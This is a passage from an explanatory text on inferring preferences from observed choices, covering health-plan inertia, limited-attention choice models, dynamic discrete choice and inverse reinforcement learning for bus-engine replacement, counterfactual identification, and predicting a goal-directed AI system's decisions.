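where x is the money a family has left after paying for insurance and care, and γ measures how much it dislikes risk. To make γ easier to interpret, they ask what loss L would make a person indifferent to a coin flip that wins her $1,000 or loses her L. This is the L that solves exp(γL) + exp(−1000γ) = 2. Someone who doesn't mind risk would accept a loss of up to $1,000. With γ at 0.0016, the average estimate from the standard model, she would accept a loss of only $367. That is remarkably cautious for a workforce in which half the employees earned over $125,000.

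Suppose the high-deductible plan would leave a woman $500 better off on average, but she stays in the safer plan because she wrongly believes the high-deductible plan doesn't cover her doctor. The standard model leaves out this belief, so under that model her choice implies that avoiding the risk is worth at least $500 to her. If employees had instead known less about the safer plan and avoided it for that reason, the model would have underestimated their aversion to risk.

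To measure these other influences, Handel and Kolstad sent a survey to 4,500 employees early in 2012, a few months after the annual choice of plan. They received 1,661 replies and linked each one to the person's choices and medical claims. They had deliberately contacted many members of the less popular plan, so they weighted the replies to match the whole workforce.

Only 35% of respondents knew that both plans covered the same doctors. Of these, 23% had chosen the high-deductible plan, compared with 6% of those who thought the low-deductible plan covered more doctors. Differences in health do not explain the gap, since the high-deductible plan would have been cheaper for a similar share of both groups. Many people also dreaded the paperwork. Among members of the low-deductible plan, 29% expected the high-deductible plan to involve more than 20 hours of it, compared with only 6% of people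 who had been in that plan for a year.

The full model adds sums of money to x to represent these influences. A family gets an extra amount η for any plan it is already in, which represents inertia, the tendency to stay put whatever the alternatives. The high-deductible plan also gains or loses value according to the family's survey answers. For example, believing that the other plan covered more doctors made the high-deductible plan worth about $2,300 less to an employee. For people who strongly disliked paperwork, each hour they expected to spend on it lowered the plan's value by another $139. Not every estimate makes sense, since people who got a question about the high-deductible plan's financial terms wrong valued the plan $98 more than people who knew the terms, although this difference is well within the margin of error.

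| Model | Largest acceptable loss in the coin flip | Average loss from a forced move to the high-deductible plan | Part of that loss due to risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude to risk only | $367 | $1,237 | $511 |
| With inertia | $813 | $874 | $148 |
| With inertia and survey answers | $920 | $788 | $62 |
| Nobody minds risk | $1,000 | $726 | $0 |

Most of the apparent caution disappears once the model includes inertia, which Handel and Kolstad estimated from company records without the survey. When they instead left inertia out and kept the survey answers, the acceptable loss was $914, almost the same as in the full model. The two kinds of evidence overlap, probably because people who have not looked at the plans tend both to keep their current plan and to know little. The estimate of risk aversion is therefore fairly robust, but it is less clear how much of the remaining behaviour comes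 from inertia and how much from ignorance.

### Moving everybody to the cheaper plan

In 2013 the company withdrew the low-deductible plan. We don't need a model to predict that people would then be in the high-deductible plan, but how much the move harmed them depends on why they had avoided that plan. If they disliked risk, they lost something they valued. If they wrongly feared losing their doctors, they would find that they could still see them.

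Handel and Kolstad therefore assume that false beliefs affect what people choose but not how well off they are once they have joined a plan. This normative assumption is easy to accept for the doctors but harder for paperwork, because the table treats all the expected hours as imaginary and some may be real. If a woman who strongly dislikes paperwork really spends eight more hours on it, she loses another $1,110, which is more than the average loss in the full model.

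Leaving out the survey answers more than doubles the estimated loss from risk, from $62 to $148. The total loss rises by only about 11%, from $788 to $874, because $726 of it does not depend on attitudes to risk. This $726 is the average amount by which the employees' share of the bills would exceed what they received in return.

Even if nobody minded risk, the median employee forced to move to the high-deductible plan would lose $792. This is hard to reconcile with the calculation that 60% of employees would have been better off in that plan in 2011. The loss suggests that many employees who kept the old plan were right to do so on financial grounds alone, whatever they knew about the alternative.

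A company might still want to make the change if paying part of the bill leads employees to cut back on wasteful care. The RAND Health Insurance Experiment, an American study, estimated the price elasticity of medical spending at about 0.18. Employees in the high-deductible plan would pay about 35% of their bills on average, so at that elasticity they would use about 6% less care. If all of that care is waste, the savings justify the change when the elasticity is above 0.178 in the full model, or above 0.197 in the model without survey answers. RAND's figure falls between the two, so the change is worthwhile only in the full model, which uses the survey answers to measure ignorance. But if people value the care they give up at the price they would have paid for it, the thresholds rise to 0.258 and 0.286, and the change is not worthwhile in either model.

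### When ignorance is a result of preference

People answered the survey after choosing a plan, so some may have given answers that made their choice look sensible. Handel and Kolstad note that members of the low-deductible plan often said they were "not sure" about the alternative, which does little to justify rejecting it. Of all the members of the low-deductible plan, 71% also knew that money in the savings account carries over from year to year, which is an advantage of the plan they had rejected. These answers make widespread rationalisation unlikely, though Handel and Kolstad accept that they cannot rule it out.

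Accurate answers can mislead as well. A woman who can't bear the thought of a large medical bill has no reason to find out how large the deductible is. She would truthfully say she doesn't know, but telling her would not change her choice. The full model assumes that, among people of the same age, sex and income, attitudes to risk are unrelated to survey answers. If the most cautious people are also the least informed, the model attributes some of their caution to ignorance, and moving them to a high-deductible plan would hurt them more than the model predicts.

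In the survey, 51% of people who had just joined the high-deductible plan knew its deductible, compared with 53% of longer-standing members and 22% of people in the other plan. Handel and Kolstad infer from this that people learn little from being in a plan. If so, new members must have learned about the deductible before or while they chose. Learning about the plan may have persuaded them to join, or they may have already decided to join and then looked up the details.

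The company could test this by writing to a random half of its employees before the next round of choices to tell them that both plans cover the same doctors. If the false belief about doctors fully explains the difference between the groups, the share choosing the high-deductible plan should rise from about 6% to about 23% among recipients who held that belief. If the belief is only a by-product of lack of interest, the share should stay near 6%. The letter would have to avoid reminding people to choose, since a reminder might also reduce inertia.

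### Making people choose again

Comparing new employees with existing ones can reveal inertia, because new employees have to choose a plan, while existing employees keep their old one if they do nothing. *Adverse Selection and Inertia in Health Insurance Markets* (Handel, 2013) studies inertia using a major change in the insurance that a large firm offered. In LSE's *Nudging people with better information may actually hurt health insurance markets* (2014), a short account for general readers, Handel compares employees who joined in the year premiums rose with those who had joined the year before. Each group had about 1,500 people, with almost identical demographics. The newcomers were much less likely to choose comprehensive insurance, which many of the previous year's recruits already had and kept by default. Handel estimates that inertia cost employees an average of $2,032 a year.

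The firm could use the newcomers' choices to forecast what would happen if everybody had to choose afresh at the new premiums. As long as a year in a plan had not changed what existing employees wanted, the firm wouldn't need to know whether they had forgotten the deadline, missed the news about premiums or put off the effort. It would need to know the cause if it wanted to achieve the same result with a reminder, which would do nothing for people who found the forms too much trouble. The cause also affects how much of the $2,032 is a true loss, since avoiding an unpleasant task is itself a benefit.

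The forecast also assumes that premiums stay the same afterwards. Suppose ten employees share a generous plan whose premium equals their average medical costs. Five have costs of $2,000 a year each and the other five have costs of $10,000, so the premium is $6,000. If three of the healthy employees look at their options and leave, the average cost of the remaining seven is about $7,700. Once the premium rises to match, the last two healthy employees may leave too. If they do, the other five will each pay $10,000. Economists call this process adverse selection.

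Handel (2011), in *Adverse Selection and Switching Costs in Health Insurance Markets*, an earlier version of the study, simulated a policy that helps people overcome inertia. With premiums fixed, the policy made employees better off, but when premiums adjusted to reflect who was in each plan, it doubled the existing welfare loss from adverse selection. Handel, Kolstad and Spinnewijn (2015), in *Information Frictions and Adverse Selection*, similarly found that policies that reduce ignorance and other frictions led the market in their setting to unravel almost completely, although payments that compensate for differences in members' health greatly reduced the harm.

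An analyst can forecast the immediate effect of making people choose again without knowing much about their motives. Forecasting the effect after premiums have changed to levels no employee has yet faced requires an estimate of how people respond to price and risk. The newcomers' choices at one set of premiums do not reveal this directly.

### Working out what somebody noticed

An analyst who has no survey and no newcomers may still have seen the same person choose from several lists. In 2012, Yusufcan Masatlioglu, Daisuke Nakajima and Erkut Ozbay published a theory of what such choices reveal if people overlook some of their options. *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* (Akgün and Gerasimou, 2026) defines it formally. A person notices only a subset Γ(A) of a list A and picks the option in that subset that she ranks highest, using the same ranking for every list.

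Suppose an employer offers a high-deductible plan, a low-deductible plan and a plan that covers only one clinic, and a woman picks the high-deductible plan. The next year the employer drops the one-clinic plan, and she picks the low-deductible plan. If she noticed both deductible plans each time, a fixed ranking cannot explain her choices, because dropping the one-clinic plan would not change which of the other two she ranks higher.

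The theory assumes that removing an option she has not noticed leaves the set of options she notices unchanged. In symbols, if z is not in Γ(A), then Γ(A) = Γ(A without z). So if she had overlooked z, she would have picked x again after z was removed. Her choice changed, so she must have noticed z when all three plans were available. She still picked x then, so she prefers x to z.

We still cannot tell whether she prefers x or y. She may prefer x but have overlooked it on the shorter list, perhaps because she read the brochure to compare three plans but did not think it worth the trouble for two. Or she may prefer y but have overlooked it on the longer list.

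The assumption about attention is plausible if she screens plans by some simple feature, such as the insurer's name. It is less plausible if long lists put her off, because then even a plan she never reads about can stop her from noticing others. Akgün and Gerasimou also consider a theory for that case, in which if she notices an option on a long list, she would also notice it on any shorter list that includes it. She picked x from the three plans, so she must have noticed it there and also when only x and y were available. She picked y then, so she prefers y to x.

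| Assumption about attention | What her two choices reveal | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Removing an unnoticed plan does not change what she notices | She prefers x to z | x or y |
| A plan she notices on a long list is also noticed on a shorter one | She prefers y to x | x or z |

If both assumptions hold, the two choices determine her complete ranking: y, then x, then z. If only one holds, an adviser needs to know which, because the assumptions support different conclusions from the same behaviour.

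### When complete data still fit several rankings

Observing more choices does not always resolve the ambiguity. Suppose we also see the woman choose x from x and z, and z from y and z. We now know what she picks from every possible list of these plans. Akgün and Gerasimou analyse the same example with different letters and find 11 versions of the 2012 theory that fit all four choices. Each version consists of a ranking and a description of what she notices on each list.

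She prefers x to z in all 11 versions, but the position of y varies. Plan y is her least favourite in six versions, her second choice in three and her favourite in two, so she prefers x to y in nine of the 11. This count only reflects how many patterns of attention are compatible with each ranking, so it does not make it 82% likely that she prefers x to y.

Akgün and Gerasimou propose selecting the versions closest to ordinary rational choice. If two versions have the same ranking, and in one she notices at least as much on every list and more on some, they discard the other. This leaves three of the 11 versions, one for each possible position of y, because the rule compares only versions that share a ranking and so can never eliminate a ranking. The selection gives a simpler account of her attention but does not help an adviser decide whether to recommend x or y. Akgün and Gerasimou mention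 that one could also compare versions with different rankings, but warn that this may discard information about what is good for the person.

They then applied the method to experiments in which members of Ravelry, a social network for people who knit and crochet, chose between knitted garments. In one experiment, 277 participants chose from every possible list of two or more dresses out of four. A fixed ranking with full attention perfectly explained the choices of 195 participants. The 2012 theory explained those of 75 of the other 82, but it also explained those of 37% of simulated participants who chose at random. For a typical participant it explained, 1,643 versions of the theory fitted the choices, and eight remained after selection. For two participants, only one version remained.

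In another experiment, with five ponchos, the researchers had choices from only 16 of the 26 possible lists. The theory could explain every participant's choices, but it could also explain those of every simulated participant who chose at random, so its perfect fit was no evidence that the knitters had overlooked anything.

Akgün and Gerasimou also tried the simpler explanation that these participants had a fixed ranking, noticed everything and occasionally made a mistake. In both experiments this usually produced a single best-fitting ranking for each person, almost always with only one or two choices counted as mistakes. An adviser can learn more about what somebody wants this way, but only by treating the choices that don't fit as errors. If the woman with the health plans had overlooked one of them, the choice counted as a mistake could be the one that reflected her preference.

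## Replacing bus engines: what-if questions that survive unknown preferences

The employees choosing health plans may have overlooked some of their options. But even if people notice every option, know the odds and never make a mistake, an analyst may be unable to work out what they want from their choices when today's choice affects tomorrow's situation. An option may then be attractive in itself or because of what it leads to.

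In 1987 the economist John Rust published a study of how a manager decided when to replace bus engines. An engine costs more to run as its mileage rises, while replacing it is expensive but resets the mileage to zero. Rust estimated these costs from the manager's decisions, then predicted how often the manager would replace engines if the cost of replacement changed. Economists call his model a dynamic discrete choice model because the manager repeatedly picks from a short list of actions, and each choice affects the situation he faces next.

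### How the model works

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Rust and Pranjal Rawat, describes the general form of the model. The state s is the condition of the bus, such as its mileage. The reward r(s, a) is what the manager gains or loses now by taking action a in that state. The transition probability p(s′|s, a) is the chance that the next state is s′ after that action. The discount factor β is the weight he gives to the next period relative to this one. It measures ordinary patience, as δ did in the model of deadlines, not present bias.

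The total value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever it leads:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β·Σ p(s′|s, a)·V(s′).

V(s) is the value of being in state s before the manager knows the particular circumstances of the day. The survey calls the formula for it the soft Bellman equation:

V(s) = σ·log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/σ).

The number σ measures how much those circumstances vary. When σ is close to zero, V(s) is the value of the best action. Otherwise it is somewhat higher, because the manager can take advantage of days that favour one action or another. Each equation uses the other's result, so a computer starts from a guess and applies them repeatedly until the values stop changing.

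The last step gives the probability of each action:

P(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′)/σ).

With two actions, this "softmax" formula is the noisy-choice formula from the lunch example. The precision k is 1/σ, and the gap between the options now includes their effects on the future.

Suppose a new engine costs nothing extra to run in its first year and is old after that. Each year the manager can keep an old engine, at a cost of 1, or replace it, at a cost of 3, so that the bus starts the next year with a new one. Costs are in units of σ, and β is 0.9. Solving the equations gives a value of −7.62 for a bus with an old engine and −6.86 for one with a new engine. Keeping an old engine is therefore worth −1 + 0.9 × (−7.62) = −7.86, and replacing it is worth −3 + 0.9 × (−6.86) = −9.17. Keeping it is worth 1.31 more, so the manager replaces 21% of old engines each year.

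### Why he doesn't always do the same thing

Economists attribute the 21% to reasons that the manager can see and the analyst can't. In some years a mechanic may be free or a supplier may offer a discount, which gives the manager a good reason to replace an engine he would otherwise keep. The softmax formula follows if these unseen reasons have an extreme value distribution, the one that misled the observer most in Heidhues and Strack's test.

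Machine-learning researchers reached the same formula differently, by adding σ times the entropy of the policy to the reward. Entropy is zero for someone who always takes the same action and highest for someone who takes all actions equally often, so a person with this reward prefers to behave randomly. Engineers add the term because a program that learns by trial and error has to keep trying every action. In the bus example, the term adds 0.52 to the reward in each year that the manager has a choice, which is also the average benefit that an economist would attribute to his unseen reasons.

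Some methods instead treat the randomness as error. Rawat and Rust give the example of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir introduced in 2007. It uses the softmax formula but calculates the value of each action as if the person would choose perfectly from then on. With the costs above, it predicts the manager will replace 25% of old engines. Raising the replacement cost from 3 to about 3.2 brings the prediction back to 21%, so his behaviour still doesn't show whether he makes mistakes.

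The explanation matters if the company wants to intervene. Suppose it orders him to keep every old engine. Over the life of the bus, the order makes him worse off by about 2.4 units if he had good reasons for his replacements or enjoyed variety, but better off by about 2.3 units if the replacements were slips.

### Different rewards, identical choices

From here on, we assume that the economists' explanation is right, that the manager is fully rational, and that the analyst knows β, σ and the transition probabilities. Even then, the analyst cannot recover the rewards.

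Let Φ(s) be any number attached to each state, and replace the reward with

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + β·E[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s),

where E[Φ(s′)] is the average of Φ over the states that may come next. The manager's choices don't change. Each period adds the discounted Φ of the next state, and the period after subtracts the same amount again. Over the whole future, everything cancels except the very first term, −Φ(s), which he cannot affect because he is already in state s. Andrew Ng and colleagues named this kind of change "reward shaping" in 1999.

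To check this on the bus, let Φ be 2 for an old engine and 0 for a new one. The reward for a year with a new engine rises by 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. The reward for keeping an old engine changes by 0.9 × 2 − 2 = −0.2, and the reward for replacing it changes by 0.9 × 0 − 2 = −2. The three rewards are now 1.8, −1.2 and −5. With these rewards, the manager likes having new engines, perhaps because passengers complain less, but finds replacement more troublesome than we thought. The value of a bus with an old engine falls by 2, to −9.62, and the value of one with a new engine stays at −6.86. Keeping is worth −1.2 + 0.9 × (−9.62) = −9.86, and replacing is worth −5 + 0.9 × (−6.86) = −11.17. The gap is still 1.31, so he still replaces 21%.

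In a third account, each reward equals the logarithm of the probability of that action. Rawat and Rust point out that such rewards can always fit the data perfectly. Here they are 0 for a new engine, −0.24 for keeping an old one and −1.55 for replacing it. The value of every state is then zero, so the manager gains nothing by looking ahead, yet he behaves exactly like the careful planner we started with.

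| | Costs only | Likes new engines | No gain from looking ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for a year with a new engine | 0 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Reward for keeping an old engine | −1 | −1.2 | −0.24 |
| Reward for replacing an old engine | −3 | −5 | −1.55 |
| Share of old engines he replaces now | 21% | 21% | 21% |
| With a subsidy of 1 per replacement | 37% | 37% | 37% |
| With 20% off his replacement cost | 30% | 37% | 26% |
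| With longer-lasting engines | 29% | 50% | 21% |

In the last row, the company buys engines that have a 50% chance of still counting as new after each year. This changes the transition probabilities, so the accounts now predict different choices. The manager who likes new engines now expects to enjoy the extra 1.8 for several years, so he replaces half his old engines. The terms we added to his rewards cancelled only because they matched the old probabilities.

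### What it takes to recover the rewards

Rust in 1994, and Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar in 2002, worked out how much the analyst has to assume. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021) count the restrictions needed in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*. With X states and A actions, the analyst has A·X rewards to find. The probabilities of the actions in each state add up to 1, so the data supply only (A − 1)·X independent numbers. The analyst therefore needs X further restrictions, one for each state, even if he already knows the discount factor and the distribution of the unseen reasons.

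The bus example has three rewards, one observed probability and two states, so it needs two restrictions. If workshop records show that a new engine costs nothing extra and an old one costs 1, the 21% implies that replacement costs 3. In his own study, Rust assumed that replacement costs the same whatever the old engine's mileage, and that running costs are zero at zero mileage. Kalouptsidi and colleagues note that the first assumption may be false, for instance if an old engine's resale price depends on its mileage. The model's fit would not reveal a false restriction, because the model would still match the manager's behaviour perfectly.

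Watching the manager in a second environment would help more than watching him for longer in the first. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof by Haoyang Cao and colleagues that an analyst can recover the rewards, up to an added constant, from two environments whose transition probabilities differ enough. The company could try the longer-lasting engines at one depot. If the manager then replaced 50% of old engines there, the company would know that he liked new ones. The unknown constant doesn't matter, because adding the same amount to every reward never affects what he does.

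### Which predictions survive

The subsidy row of the table shows that a company can predict some responses without knowing which account is true. Kalouptsidi and colleagues proved that a prediction of behaviour is safe, whatever the transition probabilities, if the change adds to each reward an amount the analyst can state in advance, multiplies all the rewards by the same number, or adds the same number to all of them. They also proved that predictions for any other change to the rewards are safe only under special conditions, which the analyst has to check against the transition data.

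We can see why by comparing two extreme plans for a bus with an old engine. Under the costs-only account, always keeping the engine is worth −10, and replacing every engine as soon as it is old is worth −15.79. If the manager likes new engines, the plans are worth −12 and −17.79. The difference, which we can infer from his behaviour, is 5.79 in both cases. A subsidy of 1 per replacement raises the value of the second plan by 5.26 under either account. With longer-lasting engines, always keeping is better by 1.4 under the costs-only account, but always replacing is better by 4.2 if he likes new engines.

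A fixed subsidy also raises the manager's own welfare by the same amount under all three accounts, about 2.3 for a bus with an old engine. Other changes can have a predictable effect on behaviour but not on welfare. Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that predicting the effect on welfare requires additional conditions. Known additions to the rewards, such as this subsidy, meet them.

The effects of percentage changes are harder to predict because the size of the change depends on the initial cost. Taking 20% off the replacement cost is worth 0.6 to a manager whose cost is 3 but 1 to a manager whose cost is 5. This affects Rust's prediction of how many engines the manager would replace at different costs. The forecast doesn't depend on Rust's restrictions if the price of an engine rises by a known sum, but it does if mechanics' wages rise by 10% and the analyst has to infer how much of the replacement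 cost is labour.

Kalouptsidi and colleagues use an imaginary firm to show how badly this can go wrong. The firm enters and leaves a market as demand changes. It pays 9 to enter and 5.5 in fixed costs each period it stays, and receives 10 for its equipment when it leaves. An analyst knows the firm's profits before fixed costs and its exact probability of being active in every situation, but not these three amounts. Economists usually assume that either the value of the equipment or the fixed costs are zero. The table gives the results for the middle level of demand.

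| | True amounts | Assuming the equipment is worth nothing | Assuming no fixed costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of entering | 9 | −0.5 | 113.5 |
| Value of equipment on leaving | 10 | 0 | 120 |
| Chance of entering now | 87% | 87% | 87% |
| Chance of entering with 0.9 off the cost | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Chance of entering with 10% off the cost | 90% | 87% | 99.8% |
| Chance of staying now | 81% | 81% | 81% |
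| Chance of staying with 10% off the cost | 70% | 81% | 0.4% |

The true entry cost is 9, so 0.9 off and 10% off are the same policy. An analyst who assumes the equipment is worthless infers that firms receive 0.5 for entering. A 10% discount would slightly reduce that payment, so he treats it as a small tax and predicts slightly less entry. An analyst who assumes no fixed costs infers an enormous entry cost, so a 10% discount seems large enough to make firms leave almost at once just to enter again.

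Analysts can reliably predict what people would do if an option were removed, as long as the transition probabilities for the remaining options stay the same. In 1998, for example, Donna Gilleskie simulated what patients would do without access to medical care in the first days of an illness. Predicting the effect of adding an option is harder, because the analyst has to know how much people would value it. Analysts also generally cannot reliably predict what one group would do if it faced another group's costs, such as how many dentists would open practices in one region if entry cost as little as in another.

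Changes to transition probabilities are usually unsafe, but changes to demand in the imaginary firm's market are an exception. The firm cannot influence demand, which affects only the profits that the analyst already knows. When Kalouptsidi and colleagues also made high, middle and low demand equally likely in every period, all three versions of the model predicted the same 87% chance of entry. The longer-lasting engines are different, because they change how long the manager enjoys a benefit that the analyst cannot see.

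### Putting a price on the noise

The subsidy of 1 was in units of σ, but a company pays in euros. If one unit is worth €1,000 to the manager, a subsidy of €1,000 raises his replacement rate to 37%. If one unit is worth €2,000, the same payment is half a unit and raises the rate to 29%. To predict the effect of a payment, the company needs to know how heavily the manager weighs money against the unseen reasons, just as the canteen needed the voucher to separate the value gap from precision.

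Kalouptsidi and colleagues estimated this quantity for American farmers who decide each year whether to plant crops. The financial return to planting varies with prices and costs, and farmers' responses to that variation show how much weight they give a dollar. One unit of noise was worth an estimated $734 an acre, with a 95% confidence interval from $358 to $1,110. A payment of $100 an acre could therefore be worth from 0.09 to 0.28 units. More data would reduce this uncertainty, but not the ambiguity between rewards.

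The farmers' costs of changing how they use their land are as hard to infer as the manager's rewards. An earlier study by Paul Scott had set the costs of leaving land without crops to zero, apart from the measurable returns. Kalouptsidi and colleagues, Scott among them, replaced this assumption with data on land sales, treating the price of a field as the value of owning it. They estimated that taking a field out of crops cost an average of $2,380 an acre, and rejected the assumption of zero.

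Correcting it did not change the predicted long-run response to a lasting change in crop returns. But it reversed the direction of the predicted response to a rise in the cost of replanting, such as a fertiliser tax might cause. The corrected forecast remains uncertain because using land prices means assuming that buyers pay what a field is worth to its owner.

### A tax reform that nobody had tried

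Denmark has long had one of the highest taxes on new cars in the world, and the tax has changed so little that researchers cannot look up how people responded to a lower one. Kenneth Gillingham, Rust and three colleagues (2022) estimated Danish drivers' preferences from how they bought, kept and traded cars under the high tax, and then simulated other tax rates. According to Rawat and Rust's survey, the 2022 study found that Denmark could cut the tax on new cars and raise the tax on fuel in a way that would make most citizens better off, bring in more revenue from cars and reduce carbon dioxide emissions.

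Part of this question resembles the subsidy for bus engines. A car tax may be a percentage, but the analyst can look up the price it applies to and convert the tax into a sum of money in advance, which he couldn't do with a percentage of an unseen cost. The harder part is that a cheaper new car also affects the prices of used ones. Gillingham and colleagues had to calculate new prices at which people would be willing to hold all the cars, and those prices depend on how the model describes drivers.

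Such simulations, which the survey compares to crash tests, are quicker and cheaper than trying a policy on a whole country. Rust co-wrote both the survey and the Danish study, so this is not an independent assessment. There is some outside evidence that the approach can work. In 2006, Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin estimated a model from the control group of a field experiment, and it accurately predicted how the treatment group changed its behaviour. Passing such a test shows that a model's assumptions were good enough for one change, but the model may still fail on a different kind of change.

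### Giving a range instead of a number

If the accounts disagree, the analyst can report the range of answers they allow. Suppose invoices show that replacing an engine costs the manager between 2 and 3.8 units more than keeping the old one for another year. The costs-only account is at one end of this range, and the account in which he likes new engines is at the other. With longer-lasting engines, he would replace between 29% and 50% of old ones. The company can conclude that the share replaced will rise from 21% and order at least enough engines to replace 29%.

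Without the invoices, the range would run from almost no replacements to almost all of them. Its width depends on what the analyst assumes, and a reader who doubts an assumption can see how much it narrowed the range. Only a few kinds of what-if question have a single answer, so *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues, 2026) develops a general method for finding the range of possible answers. An earlier version, *Partial Identification and Inference for Dynamic Models and Counterfactuals*, explains that when the outcome is a single number, such as a policy's average effect on welfare, the possible answers form an interval whose ends can be calculated.

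A range doesn't imply that values in the middle are more likely than those at the ends. An analyst who finds some accounts more plausible than others could weight them and report an average, but the answer would then depend on the weights.

### When the goal is known but the beliefs are not

The analyst took the bus manager's beliefs as known and tried to infer his rewards. In some settings, assuming the rewards and inferring the beliefs is more reasonable. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study of professional tennis players, who presumably want to win the game they are serving. With the reward fixed, the researchers could infer what the players believed about how the direction of a serve affected their chances, although they also had to restrict the form those beliefs could take. They concluded that the players served less well than they could because their beliefs were distorted. This conclusion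 assumes that a player always picks the best serve given what he believes. If players sometimes fail to do so, the researchers will have mistaken some of their lapses for false beliefs.

Bellot and colleagues asked how far an observer who knows an AI system's goal, but not its beliefs, can predict its behaviour in a new situation. Their system pursues its goal without error and has correct beliefs about the environment where it has been observed. Observers can see how well each decision scores on the measure the system is trying to maximise, but not what the system believes would happen in other environments.

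Bellot and colleagues call a system weakly predictable in a new situation if observers can rule out at least one of its possible decisions, and strongly predictable if they can rule out all but one. With three treatments, an observer might be able to rule out the most dangerous one but not tell which of the other two the system will choose. With only two treatments, ruling one out leaves the other, so the definitions coincide.

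In the medical example, 40% of patients already have the blood pressure that the new drug will impose. The drug changes nothing for them, so the system must expect the results already observed. Treatment 1 succeeds for all of them (40% of all patients), and treatment 0 succeeds for half of them (20% of all patients). Nobody has observed how the other 60% would respond at the new blood pressure. They may differ from the first group in fitness or habits, so the system might expect a treatment to succeed for all of them or none.

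| | Lowest success rate it might expect | Highest success rate it might expect |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 40% | 100% |
| Treatment 0 | 20% | 80% |

The preference gap in favour of a treatment is the success rate that the system expects from it minus the rate it expects from the other treatment. The range given earlier follows from the table. The gap in favour of treatment 1 could be as low as 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, and the gap in favour of treatment 0 could be as low as 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. Observers could rule out a treatment only if the smallest possible gap in favour of the other one were above zero.

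Theorem 1 of the paper turns this reasoning into a general test. For a case like this one, with only two treatments, observers can predict that the system will choose treatment 1 exactly when

P₁(level, success) > P₀(level, success) + 1 − P₀(level).

P₁ and P₀ are probabilities in the existing data under treatments 1 and 0, and "level" means that a patient already has the blood pressure the drug will impose. The left side is the worst the system might expect from treatment 1, and the right side is the best it might expect from treatment 0. Whenever neither treatment passes the test against the other, Bellot and colleagues can construct two internal models that fit all the data but lead to opposite decisions.

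The test becomes easier to pass as the new situation becomes more familiar. Suppose that 80% of patients already have the level that the drug imposes, and that treatment 1 still works for all of them and treatment 0 for half. The system must expect treatment 1 to succeed for at least 80% of patients and treatment 0 for at most 40% + 20% = 60%, so it will choose treatment 1 whatever it believes about the other 20%. With these success rates, we can predict this choice whenever more than two thirds of patients already have the level.

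Observing the system in several environments can also narrow the gap, for the same reason that a second depot would help the bus company. But if observers know only that something about blood pressure will change, and not what, no amount of data from the original environment lets them rule out any decision.

### What this would require of a person

Suppose a doctor takes the place of the medical system. To apply Theorem 1 to her, we would have to assume that she cares only about the success rate we measure, knows the true success rates for her current patients, and always prescribes the treatment she expects to do best. These assumptions rule out forgetting, following habit or avoiding a treatment because of the paperwork. They would be false for the employees who kept their old health plans, and we couldn't justify them for anyone whose degree of rationality we don't know.

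Bellot and colleagues relax each of these conditions separately. If the system's beliefs about its current patients can be slightly wrong, the smallest gaps in the medical example fall from −0.4 and −0.8 to about −0.55 and −0.88. If the system instead aims at its own idea of health, which agrees with the measured success in at least 90% of successful cases, the smallest gaps are −0.64 and −0.82. If its idea of health might have nothing to do with the measured one, both fall to −1, and we can't infer anything from its past behaviour about which treatment it will choose.

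They also allow for a system that reliably rejects a treatment only if the alternative is better by more than some margin. In the example where 80% of patients already have the right blood pressure, treatment 1 is better by at least 20 percentage points, so a doctor who can overlook differences of up to 10 points would still choose it. A doctor who can overlook differences of up to 30 points might not.

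This allowance suits a doctor who ignores small differences better than one who occasionally slips. The softmax formula gives every action some chance, so we could never rule out a treatment, only put a lower limit on the probability that she chooses the better one. If her precision is 10 for each unit of success rate, a gap of at least 0.2 means she chooses treatment 1 at least 88% of the time. If we don't know her precision, we can say only that she chooses it more than half the time, and even that would be false if she prescribed treatment 0 out of habit.

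## A forgetful user: simulating behaviour under many assumptions at once

A doctor who has forgotten part of what a patient told her may still choose sensibly given what she remembers. Someone who knew how her memory worked could predict some of her mistakes instead of treating them as noise. *Computational Rationality as a Theory of Interaction* (Oulasvirta, Jokinen and Howes, 2022) reviews a theory intended to make such predictions. Its core assumption is that people do what is best for them, given the limits of their minds and their experience of the task.

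### The best policy within stated limits

Lewis, Howes and Singh (2014), in *Computational Rationality*, explain how to turn this assumption into predictions. The researcher specifies a utility function U, the environment to which the person has adapted, and a description of what her mind can do, such as how much it can hold and how long each mental step takes. A mind with these limits can run only some programs, which are ways of turning what she has seen into what she does next. The theory predicts that she will use the program

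P* = argmax E[U(h)], taken over the programs her mind can run,

where h is the sequence of things she sees and does while running the program. Each program produces a policy, so the planner in this theory is simply "follow the best policy within the limits". She doesn't have to work out that policy herself. Practice, instruction or evolution may have led her to it, and only the researcher does the calculation.

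The assumption rules out many explanations, because a researcher who has fixed the utility and the limits can't adjust the policy to match the data. For example, if the woman with the umbrella can carry it on wet mornings and leave it at home on clear ones, she can also do the reverse. This rules out the idea that she wants to get soaked, since she would then be passing up a better policy she could follow.

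But this works only if the researcher can't choose the limits freely. Suppose we claimed that her mind could run only one program, her present routine. That routine would then be the best policy available to her whatever she wanted, as with Armstrong and Mindermann's indifferent planner. So we need separate evidence for the limits, for example from experiments on memory or reaction times.

The theory also assumes that people do the best they can. In a related article, Howes, Lewis and Singh (2014) explain that when a prediction fails, the researcher revises the account of the limits, so the optimality assumption is "maintained (but not tested)". Lewis and colleagues accept that different limits, or a different environment, might have fitted the same behaviour. In their view, the framework can be more or less useful but can't be proved false.

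### Limits, strategies and goals in three experiments

Calculating the best policy can show that familiar evidence is weaker than it looks. When people respond to two signals in quick succession, their second response is slow. Many psychologists took this as evidence that the mind can select only one response at a time, while others thought that people were choosing to be careful. In one set of experiments, participants responded aloud to the pitch of a tone and pressed a button in response to a pattern. They earned more points for being fast but lost points if they responded in the wrong order.

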